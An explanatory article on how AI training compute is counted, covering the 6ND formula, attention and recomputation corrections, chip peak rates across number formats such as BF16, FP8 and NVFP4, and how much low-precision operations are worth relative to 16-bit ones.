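# Measuring AI compute when number formats and peak specifications keep changing

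## Operations, rates and the ways a training run is counted

In artificial intelligence, "compute" is the arithmetic that chips perform to train or run a model. A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ of these operations. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Compute has therefore become a common measure of an AI project's size, and it appears in forecasts, laws, export rules and chip makers' datasheets.

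"Compute" can refer to four quantities. Nominal operations are the additions and multiplications that a model's mathematics requires, whatever the hardware does. Executed operations are those the chips perform, which can outnumber nominal operations because software sometimes repeats a calculation to save memory. The dense peak is the highest rate at which a chip could theoretically perform operations, not counting multiplications by zero that it skips. The sustained rate is the rate at which the chip performs useful operations over a real training run, and it is always lower than the peak.

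Which quantity matters depends on who is using the figure. Forecasters plot totals against release dates, and they mainly need every model on the chart to follow the same counting rule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, an error of a few percent hardly moves the trend line, but changing the counting rule partway through could. Legislators also use totals, but they need a definition precise enough to settle cases near the legal threshold and a figure that outsiders can check. Export officials have no training run to count, so they need a rate they can read from a chip's specification before anyone has used the chip. Chip buyers want to know how long a job will take and what it will cost, both of which depend on the sustained rate.

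### Totals and rates

A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. Floating-point is the format computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part, but in AI the term FLOP often covers any arithmetic operation, including one on whole numbers. FLOP/s means operations per second, and multiplying this rate by the running time gives the total. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and would execute 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. This assumes that the chip runs at its peak for all 604,800 seconds. At 40% of the peak, the total would be about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

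The spelling causes a lot of confusion. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) uses "FLOPs" for an amount of work and "FLOPS" for a speed, so only the case of the last letter distinguishes them. Some papers use a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. It sounds like a rate but is a total, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy.

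### Why a matrix product costs 2mkn operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. When a matrix with m rows and k columns is multiplied by one with k rows and n columns, each entry of the product comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The k pairs of numbers are multiplied and the results added up, which takes k multiplications and k additions (strictly k − 1 additions, but the usual convention starts the running sum at zero and counts the first addition too). The product has m × n entries, so the whole calculation takes 2mkn operations. For example, multiplying a 2-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-2 matrix takes six operations for each of four entries, or 24 in total.

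The factor of two is less obvious than it looks, because chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, warns that some profilers, which are tools that count a model's operations, count this instruction as one operation. Chip datasheets count it as two, and Epoch AI does the same. Either convention works if used consistently, but dividing such a profiler's count by a datasheet's peak gives half the true utilisation.

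Other conventions matter less. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a method for training text models, defined an operation as a mathematical step, not a machine instruction. An exponential therefore counts as one operation, as an addition does, even if the chip takes longer to compute it. Such choices barely change the total because matrix products dominate it.

### Counting from the model: C = 6ND

The most common formula for training compute follows from the number of operations in a matrix product. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it roughly as follows. The parameters of one layer of a network form a k-by-n matrix, and the layer receives m tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by k numbers.

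1. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the layer multiplies an m-by-k matrix by its k-by-n matrix. This costs 2mkn operations. The layer has kn parameters, so the cost is 2 operations per parameter per token.
2. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. It needs one matrix product to find the effect of each parameter on the error, at a cost of another 2mkn.
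3. It needs a further product to find the effect of the layer's inputs, because the preceding layer requires that result for its own calculation. This again costs 2mkn.

The sum is 6 operations per parameter per token. Adding up all the layers, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, gives

C = 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate in studying how language models improve with size.

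The formula can go wrong at each step of the derivation. *ELECTRA* assumed that the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward pass, which gives 4 operations per parameter and a total one third lower, so older published figures are not always comparable with newer ones. If a developer freezes some parameters, training skips step 2 for them and they need 4 operations each. The table that turns tokens into numbers needs only a lookup, not multiplication, and Kaplan and colleagues left such parameters out of N. That table holds about 0.5% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B, but more than 6% in the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family.

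A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, those that a given token uses. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above Llama 3.1 405B.

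Llama itself is a dense model, meaning that every token uses every parameter, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This matches Meta's own figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares it with a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

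Most of the gap appears to come from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. 6ND omits these comparisons because they involve no parameters, and the number of operations they take per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put that number at 2 × layers × text length × width for the forward pass, where width is the count of numbers that represent a token inside the model. Training takes three times as many. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and it trained mostly on texts of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds about 4% to the operations for each token. But around 5% of the training used texts sixteen times as long, for which attention adds about 67%. Averaging these additions over the whole run brings the total to roughly 4.07 × 10²⁵ operations, very close to the detailed figure.

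Even the detailed count depends on a convention. A token can be compared only with earlier tokens, so about half of the full table of comparisons is irrelevant. The term that Kaplan and colleagues use is equivalent to counting the relevant half. *How To Scale Your Model* counts the full table, which would raise Llama's total to about 4.35 × 10²⁵ operations. Two correct counts of the same run could therefore differ by 7%. For comparison, the recommendations in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

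The short formula is good enough for most purposes, and Erben and colleagues recommend it in most cases. It becomes inaccurate when texts are very long relative to the model's width. By the textbook's count, attention requires more operations than all the other matrix products combined once the text length exceeds eight times the width, or around 64,000 tokens for a model about 8,000 wide. Some developers already prefer the longer calculation. *Apertus* (2025) replaces 6ND with a detailed count for its 70-billion-parameter model and arrives at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations.

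### Nominal and executed operations

Both the short and the detailed counts are nominal, meaning that they depend on the model and the data and would be the same on any hardware. The number of operations the chips execute can be quite different, mainly because of memory. The backward pass needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 would have to store about 84 terabytes of activations for a batch of 4 million tokens, while one of Meta's H100 chips had 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers often discard most of the activations and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them.

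Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, a paper from Nvidia, distinguish "model FLOPs" from "hardware FLOPs" for this reason. If the chips recompute everything, they run the forward pass twice, and the count rises from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, an increase of one third. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B this way, the chips would have executed about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations to produce the same model. The Nvidia researchers avoided most of the extra work by recomputing only the parts of attention that take much memory and little arithmetic, which cut the overhead to 2.7% for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Meta's engineers did not use recomputation when they trained on texts of 8,000 tokens, so Llama's model and hardware FLOPs should be fairly close, though not identical, because hardware failures also force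 a run to repeat some work.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving recomputation out of reported figures because recomputation saves memory but does not make the model more capable. This is reasonable if the figure is a proxy for capability, but a buyer of computing time still has to pay for the recomputed operations.

### Counting from the hardware: C = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

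The other standard formula needs no knowledge of the model. Multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran gives the total chip time. Multiplying that by the peak rate gives the most operations the chips could have performed, and utilisation is the fraction of this maximum that they achieved:

C = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, in two ways. AlexNet's developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each. Assuming 33% utilisation, OpenAI calculated about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations from the network's structure gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. Erben and colleagues found a larger gap when they compared the two methods on 23 models, with a difference of 1.4 times and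 considerable spread.

The formula also gives Llama's training time from its total operations. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for the main part of the training and reports a sustained rate of about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The chip's dense peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP/s, a figure that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes from Nvidia. At the sustained rate, the chips together performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 67 days without a break.

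The estimate depends on which kind of utilisation is used. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) divides nominal operations per second by the peak, so the formula gives a nominal total. Korthikanti and colleagues also define hardware utilisation, which divides executed operations per second by the same peak and gives an executed total. For their 22-billion-parameter model, MFU was 41.5% and hardware utilisation was 43.7%. The gap was small, but with full recomputation, executed operations would exceed nominal operations by a third. The peak must also match the kind of arithmetic used in the run, because datasheets list a separate peak for each kind and using the wrong one can double the estimate.

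### The origin of equal counting

The number format affects the peak rate but does not appear in 6ND, so an operation on 32-bit numbers and one on 8-bit numbers each count as one. This equal counting goes back at least to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which treated any addition or multiplication as a single operation "regardless of numerical precision (making 'FLOP' a slight misnomer)".

The post gives no argument for the rule, but there was little need for one. OpenAI was charting a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used by the largest training runs since 2012, and aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would have changed the count for a 16-bit run by a factor of two relative to a 32-bit run, which is within that margin.

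The method then spread to uses with less room for error. Epoch AI based its guide to estimating training compute largely on OpenAI's post, and Heim and Koessler recommended the guide's operation-counting method for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues both advise developers to count all operations equally. The Forum reasons that the number of operations is the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues argue that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit. Number formats, the ways of storing a number in a fixed count of bits, have continued to change since 2018. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* documents that each new format took several years to become widely used.

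## How shorter number formats raise the operation rate of a chip

Floating-point formats store numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a significand. The number −6.5, for example, equals −1.625 × 2². Its sign is negative, its exponent is 2 and its significand is 1.625, or 1.101 in binary. The significand nearly always starts with a 1, so formats omit that digit and store only the fraction after it. The number of exponent bits determines how large or small a number can be, and the number of fraction bits determines how many values fit between one power of two and the next.

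| Format (each also has one sign bit) | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Values per power of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 8,388,608 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1,024 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

FP32, or single precision, was the usual format for training neural networks until the late 2010s. FP16 halves the storage, but it overflows above 65,504 and rounds very small numbers to zero. Google's BF16 avoids most of these problems by keeping all eight of FP32's exponent bits, but it has less precision. Despite its name, TF32 uses only 19 bits. Nvidia introduced it with the A100 in 2020 to speed up existing FP32 programs. The numbers stay in memory as FP32, and the chip rounds them just before it multiplies.

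FP8 has two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent (E) and fraction (M) bits. The M stands for mantissa, an older word for significand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Investigation of FP8 Across Accelerators for LLM Inference* that E4M3 is more precise and E5M2 covers a wider range. FP8's range is so much narrower than BF16's that software first has to multiply the numbers by a scaling factor to make them fit.

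INT8 has no exponent and holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127. It also needs a scaling factor, and because its values are evenly spaced, a single outlier reduces the precision of all the smaller numbers. If the largest number in a matrix is 100, the values are about 0.8 apart and anything smaller than about 0.4 is rounded to zero.

### Sharing a scale across a block

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To make this usable, 4-bit formats divide a matrix into small blocks and give each block its own scale. MXFP4, an industry standard from the Open Compute Project, uses blocks of 32 numbers and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, uses blocks of 16 and stores the scale as an E4M3 number, which can also take values between powers of two. NVFP4 also adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4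 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

An example block holds just four numbers: 0.05, −0.21, 0.46 and 1.30. Under the usual MXFP4 rule, the scale is the power of two that brings the largest number to between 4 and 8 when the block is divided by it, in this case 0.25. In NVFP4, leaving aside the scale for the whole matrix, the ideal scale brings the largest number to 6. That scale is 1.30 / 6 ≈ 0.217, and the nearest E4M3 value is 0.21875.

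| Original | Divided by 0.25 | Divided by 0.21875 | Nearest FP4 value, in both cases | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −0.84 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.219 |
| 0.46 | 1.84 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.438 |
| 1.30 | 5.20 | 5.94 | 6 | 1.50 | 1.313 |

The 4-bit codes are identical, and only the scale differs. MXFP4 stores 1.30 as 1.50, an error of 15%, while NVFP4 is within 1%. BF16 would store it as about 1.297. Both 4-bit formats round 0.05 to zero. These numbers happen to favor NVFP4. If the block also contained 1.09, MXFP4 would store it as 1.0, which is closer than NVFP4's 0.875.

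The two designs are becoming more alike. AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, supports blocks of either 16 or 32 numbers and allows a fractional scale for MXFP4 data, according to the company's white paper on the chip's architecture.

### Why shorter numbers are faster

A chip multiplies two significands much as people do long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the rows. Two significands of p bits need p × p one-bit products, so the area of the multiplier grows roughly with the square of p. If p includes the leading 1, FP32 needs 576 one-bit products, FP16 and TF32 need 121, BF16 needs 64, E4M3 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4.

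Halving the width of a number format commonly doubles a chip's operation rate. On the H100, FP8 is exactly twice as fast as BF16. Nvidia's description of the A100 lists the same rate for BF16 and FP16 in the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Doubling is probably common because a data path that delivers 32 BF16 numbers at a time delivers 64 FP8 numbers. If the rate depended only on the multipliers, FP8 would be about four times as fast as BF16, and BF16 nearly twice as fast as FP16. The actual differences are smaller because much of a chip's area goes to adders, storage and wiring, which do not shrink with the square of the significand.

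Shorter formats also let a chip read more numbers from memory each second. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read about 1.7 trillion BF16 numbers or 3.35 trillion FP8 numbers each second. A chip often has to wait for data, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives this delay as the main reason for adding FP4 to the TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip. FP4 doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix unit. It also reduces the energy the chip uses to move data and lets larger parts of a model fit into the memory next to the arithmetic units.

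### Why chips add in longer formats

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands. Suppose every product equals 1 and the chip keeps the running sum in BF16. The sum is correct up to 256. The next number BF16 can hold is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the sum stops growing. In E4M3 it would stop at 16, and in FP32 at about 16.8 million. Chips therefore multiply in the short format and add in a longer one, often FP32.

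The name of a format describes only some of the operations in a matrix product. About half of the 2mkn operations are additions, and in an "FP8" matrix product those additions are not done in FP8.

Chips also differ in how many bits they use for the running sum. Kim and colleagues compared Nvidia's H100 with Intel's Gaudi 2 and found that no standard specifies how FP8 hardware should scale numbers or add them up. The H100 keeps FP8 sums to 14 bits, and software that needs more precision has to move them to the chip's slower general-purpose cores. The Gaudi 2 always adds in FP32. The largest E4M3 value is 448 on the H100 and 240 on the Gaudi 2, because Intel reserved more bit patterns for special values such as infinity. Intel changed this in the Gaudi 3.

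Scaling also varies. Software can use one scaling factor for a whole matrix, one for each token, or one for each group of 128 numbers, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does. Kim and colleagues report that, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using factors fixed in advance lowered the score on a school mathematics test by about five points relative to BF16, while calculating them during use did not lower it. Two chips with the same FP8 peak may therefore be performing rather different arithmetic.

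### Dense peaks by format

The table below shows the dense peak per chip in trillions of operations per second. The figures come from Nvidia's *A100 datasheet*, H100 page, specifications for eight-chip servers and page for its Rubin generation, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and AMD's page for the MI455X, which went on sale in July 2026. Where Nvidia gives only a sparse peak, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, the table shows half that figure. A dash means the manufacturer's page gives no rate.

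| Chip | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | 624 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 67 | 495 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 188 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Google TPU7x | – | – | 2,307 | – | 4,614 | – |
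| AMD MI455X | 315 | – | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 |

The figure in a single cell can vary with the product version and the datasheet. "H100" covers several products, and the NVL version has a BF16 peak of about 836 instead of 989. An earlier H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) has rounder figures, including an FP32 rate of 60 instead of 67.

On the A100, H100, B200 and TPU7x, each halving of the bits, starting from BF16, doubles the rate. But the FP8 peak is about 4.4 times the BF16 peak on Rubin, and 4 times on the MI455X. AMD reached that ratio by raising the rates for MXFP4 and MXFP8 by a factor of up to four over the previous chip, the MI355X, and those for other formats by a factor of up to two, according to its white paper. Nvidia similarly raised the FP8 peak 3.9 times from the B200 to Rubin, but the BF16 peak only 1.8 times.

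There are many other exceptions. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Google Cloud lists the same rate for FP8 and BF16 on two older chips, the v5p and the v6e. Six-bit numbers run at the 4-bit rate on the MI355X, according to AMD's brochure, but at the 8-bit rate on the MI455X and Rubin. The B300 is 24 times as fast in FP8 as in INT8, although both formats use eight bits. Nvidia cut the INT8 rate sharply between the B200 and the B300, perhaps because language models have less use for INT8. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to a chip's speed.

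### What the format does to an estimate

Llama 3.1 405B needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 67 days on 16,384 H100s at 40% of their BF16 peak. The same number of Rubin chips, also at 40% of peak, would need about 17 days in BF16 and less than 4 days in FP8. All three runs have the same training compute if operations are counted equally regardless of format. But an analyst who estimates compute from the hardware and confuses BF16 with FP8 would be off by a factor of 4.4 on Rubin, compared with a factor of 2 on the H100. Confusing BF16 with FP4 on Rubin would put the estimate off by a factor of almost nine.

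Runs that mix formats are harder still to estimate. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Google's explanation that not every function can use FP4, so the TPU 8t also has to handle mixed formats efficiently. A small share of longer arithmetic can take up a lot of the time. If a run on Rubin performs 90% of its operations in FP4 and 10% in BF16, the highest possible rate is

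1 / (0.9/35,000 + 0.1/4,000) ≈ 19,700 trillion operations per second

This is little more than half of the FP4 peak, and the BF16 operations take about half of the time.

Comparisons between machines also go wrong when they mix number formats. When Google announced Ironwood, it claimed that a group of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. That claim compared Ironwood's speed in 8-bit arithmetic with El Capitan's in 64-bit (Data Center Dynamics, *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*, 2025).

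In a comparison of many chips, Epoch AI found that, on average, TF32 is about 6 times as fast as ordinary FP32, 16-bit tensor arithmetic 11 times and INT8 13 times. Epoch AI also reports that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32. This appears to be an error, because 59 matches the sparse peak. The dense peaks give a ratio of only 30, and Epoch AI's own data for the chip imply the same.

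### How quickly developers adopt new formats

For its adoption study, Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and code for the training formats of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025, and identified the format for 272 of them. FP16 and BF16 each reached about half of new models by around their third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same path, it could be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training might come later.

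The method seems accurate where information is available, since a check against 194 hand-labelled entries found eight mistakes. The missing models are a bigger concern, because many leading developers no longer publish which number formats they use, and the first training runs to use a new format have tended to be among the largest of their year. FP8 could therefore be more common in frontier models than the study shows.

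The date also depends on when the cycle begins. The H100 has offered FP8 since 2022, so a three-to-four-year cycle starting then would already have ended. A date of 2028 makes more sense if the cycle began with the first large FP8 training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's. That model was released in December 2024.

The evidence from 2026 mostly shows which formats chip makers support, not how widely those formats are used. Google Cloud offers training recipes for the TPU7x in both FP8 and BF16, which is consistent with an unfinished transition to FP8. Nvidia presents Rubin's dense FP4 peak as a training rate, and AMD argues that fractional scales make FP4 training practical. Four-bit training may therefore arrive before FP8 becomes standard. The 2028 date is still based on the history of only two earlier formats.

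## Whether a low-precision operation trains a model as well

The Frontier Model Forum's case for equal counting depends on the assumption that an 8-bit or 4-bit operation contributes about as much to training a model as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues rely on a comparison of 32-bit and 16-bit training, which does not settle whether the assumption holds at 8 or 4 bits, where rounding is far coarser.

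An exchange rate between formats can test the assumption that their operations count equally. If a run in a short format needs r times as many operations as a BF16 run to reach the same result, usually the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), each of its operations counts as 1/r of a BF16 operation. Equal counting is exact when r = 1. If r = 1.25, 10²⁵ operations in the short format are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁴ in BF16. A format with a low exchange rate can still be a good choice if it is fast enough. If each operation counts as 0.7 of a BF16 operation and the chip performs four in the time of one BF16 operation, the short format does the equivalent of 2.8 BF16 operations in that time.

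### Low precision as a smaller model

The first general formula came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. A common form is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other letters are fitted constants. Kumar and colleagues kept this form but replaced N with an effective number of parameters:

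N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because the weights, the activations and the stored results of attention each contribute one factor. The team trained 465 models in 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters, and the largest used to check the predictions had 1.7 billion.

The simplified formula averages three sensitivities and leaves out some offsets. With all the fitted constants, N_eff is about 83% of N at 8 bits and 19% at 4 bits. Training compute is proportional to N, so a developer who enlarged the model to compensate would need about 1.2 times as many operations at 8 bits and 5 times as many at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues concluded that training at 7 to 8 bits used compute most efficiently and that training below 4 bits would require disproportionately large models.

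Those figures are for fairly crude arithmetic. The team simulated integer formats, used one scale for each whole matrix of activations, and rounded only in the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports large deviations from the formula's predictions at low precision. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and found the best precision moved to around 4 bits. An exchange rate therefore depends on both the format and the recipe, the set of techniques that limits the damage from rounding.

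### Can more training close the gap?

In the scaling law from *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025), rounding in the forward pass multiplies the effective number of parameters by eff_N, and rounding in the backward pass multiplies the effective number of tokens by eff_D. Both factors are at most 1. A low-precision model with N/eff_N parameters, trained on D/eff_D tokens, would match the original loss, so r is at most 1/(eff_N × eff_D) at any scale.

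The experiments behind this law covered Llama-style models of 30 to 200 million parameters, trained on 25 to 800 tokens per parameter, with MXFP4 as the 4-bit format. The paper's full title says that FP4 training "can be optimal", which refers to the loss for a given amount of computing time and assumes that FP4 runs up to twice as fast as FP8. It does not imply that FP4 and FP8 operations are equally useful.

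*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the penalty remains however long training lasts. In its example, one parameter has an ideal value of 0.25, but the format holds only whole numbers. Training keeps an exact copy of the parameter but computes with the rounded value. When the rounded value is 0, training raises the exact copy, and when it is 1, training lowers the copy by three times as much. The rounded value therefore repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely, and the average loss stays at three times the lowest loss the format allows.

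Their law therefore adds two error terms that do not depend on model size or data, ε_f for the forward pass and ε_b for the backward pass:

L = (A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β)^c + ε_f + ε_b + E

Here ρ_N and ρ_D play the same role as eff_N and eff_D. The team fitted the law to 375 runs with 280 to 910 million parameters, and to the published *Quartet* runs. On runs left out of the fit, the law's mean squared error was 1.6 to 11 times lower than that of the *Quartet* law.

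One of these runs shows how a small gap turns into extra tokens. A 430-million-parameter model trained on 12.8 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.245 in BF16 and 3.280 with the best NVFP4 recipe, a gap of 1.1%. The extra tokens needed to close it follow from the fitted constants:

1. In BF16, the parameter term is 0.283 and the data term is 0.344. Their sum, raised to the power c = 0.767, is 0.699. Adding E = 2.546 gives 3.245.
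2. In NVFP4, the parameter term rises to 0.298 and the two persistent errors add 0.023.
3. To bring the loss back to 3.245, the sum of the two terms has to fall to 0.601, so the data term has to fall to 0.303.
4. The data term shrinks in proportion to D^0.631, so the number of tokens must grow by a factor of (0.344/0.303)^(1/0.631) ≈ 1.22.

The NVFP4 run would need 22% more tokens, so each of its operations is worth about 0.82 of a BF16 operation. A gap of 1.1% requires this many extra tokens because most of the loss is E, which training cannot reduce. In larger models, the reducible part of the loss is smaller and the persistent errors make up a larger share of it. The next table shows the results of applying the same law to larger models, at about 30 tokens per parameter, if the developer closes the gap by enlarging the model and the dataset in equal proportion. MXFP8 is the 8-bit counterpart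 of MXFP4.

| Model | Training tokens | NVFP4 loss gap | r for NVFP4 | r for MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 million parameters | 12.8 billion | 1.1% | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 7 billion parameters | 210 billion | 1.0% | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 trillion | 0.9% | 8 | 1.2 |

If this is right, the percentage gap barely changes while the exchange rate gets much worse. Kim, Saha and colleagues therefore predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast, MXFP8 becomes the better choice for both passes at around 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. But their largest run took only about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the last two rows of the table are long extrapolations. Larger experiments suggest that these rows are too pessimistic about 4-bit training.

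### Results from larger training runs

The evidence for equal counting is strongest at 8 bits. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained models of two sizes in both FP8 and BF16 on about a trillion tokens, and the losses differed by less than 0.25%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. DeepSeek considers the difference to be within the normal randomness of training. That may overestimate the randomness, since later repeats of trillion-token runs at Nvidia differed by only about 0.06%. Still, 0.25% is an upper bound on the difference, and it agrees with the small penalty for MXFP8 in the table.

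DeepSeek needed custom software to get this result. Its H800 chips have the same 14-bit limit on FP8 sums as the H100, and in a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. The software therefore moves the partial sums into FP32 after every 128 products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes the need for such software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not good enough to be economical. It also warns that new methods may suit only the well-known model designs on which developers test them.

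The longest comparison for 4-bit training is in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mainly in NVFP4 and once mainly in FP8. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% in the last fifth, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's weights, was falling. Because the baseline was FP8, the gap to BF16 could be a little larger.

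The same paper contains the most direct measurement of an exchange rate, although it compares two 4-bit formats with each other. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found a gap to BF16 of about 1.5% for NVFP4 and 2.5% for MXFP4. With longer training, the MXFP4 version matched NVFP4 at 1.36 trillion tokens, so an MXFP4 operation was worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation. MXFP4 therefore needed about a third more operations, even though the two formats have the same bit length and run at the same speed on Nvidia's chips.

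For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the scaling law of Kim, Saha and colleagues predicts that 36% more data lowers the loss by only about 0.2%. In Nvidia's experiment, the same increase closed a gap of about one percentage point. The data and model designs differed, but the law seems to underestimate the benefit of extra training at this scale, and so to overestimate how many operations it takes to make up for low precision.

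A rough estimate for NVFP4 against BF16 can use Nvidia's measurement instead. If making up each percentage point of loss takes 36% more tokens, a gap of 1.5% corresponds to r ≈ 1.6. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, have since reduced the gap. Their recipe combines techniques from several earlier ones and finished within 1.2% of BF16 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, which would lower r to about 1.45. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, the gap was below 0.81%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports that the gap fell from 0.94% to 0.59% in one comparison.

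On this estimate, a 4-bit operation was worth between 0.6 and 0.7 of a BF16 operation in models of around 8 billion parameters. Counting the two equally would then overstate the compute of a 4-bit training run by roughly 45% to 60%, compared with a few percent for FP8. Each percentage point of improvement in loss probably takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor, so the true correction may be larger.

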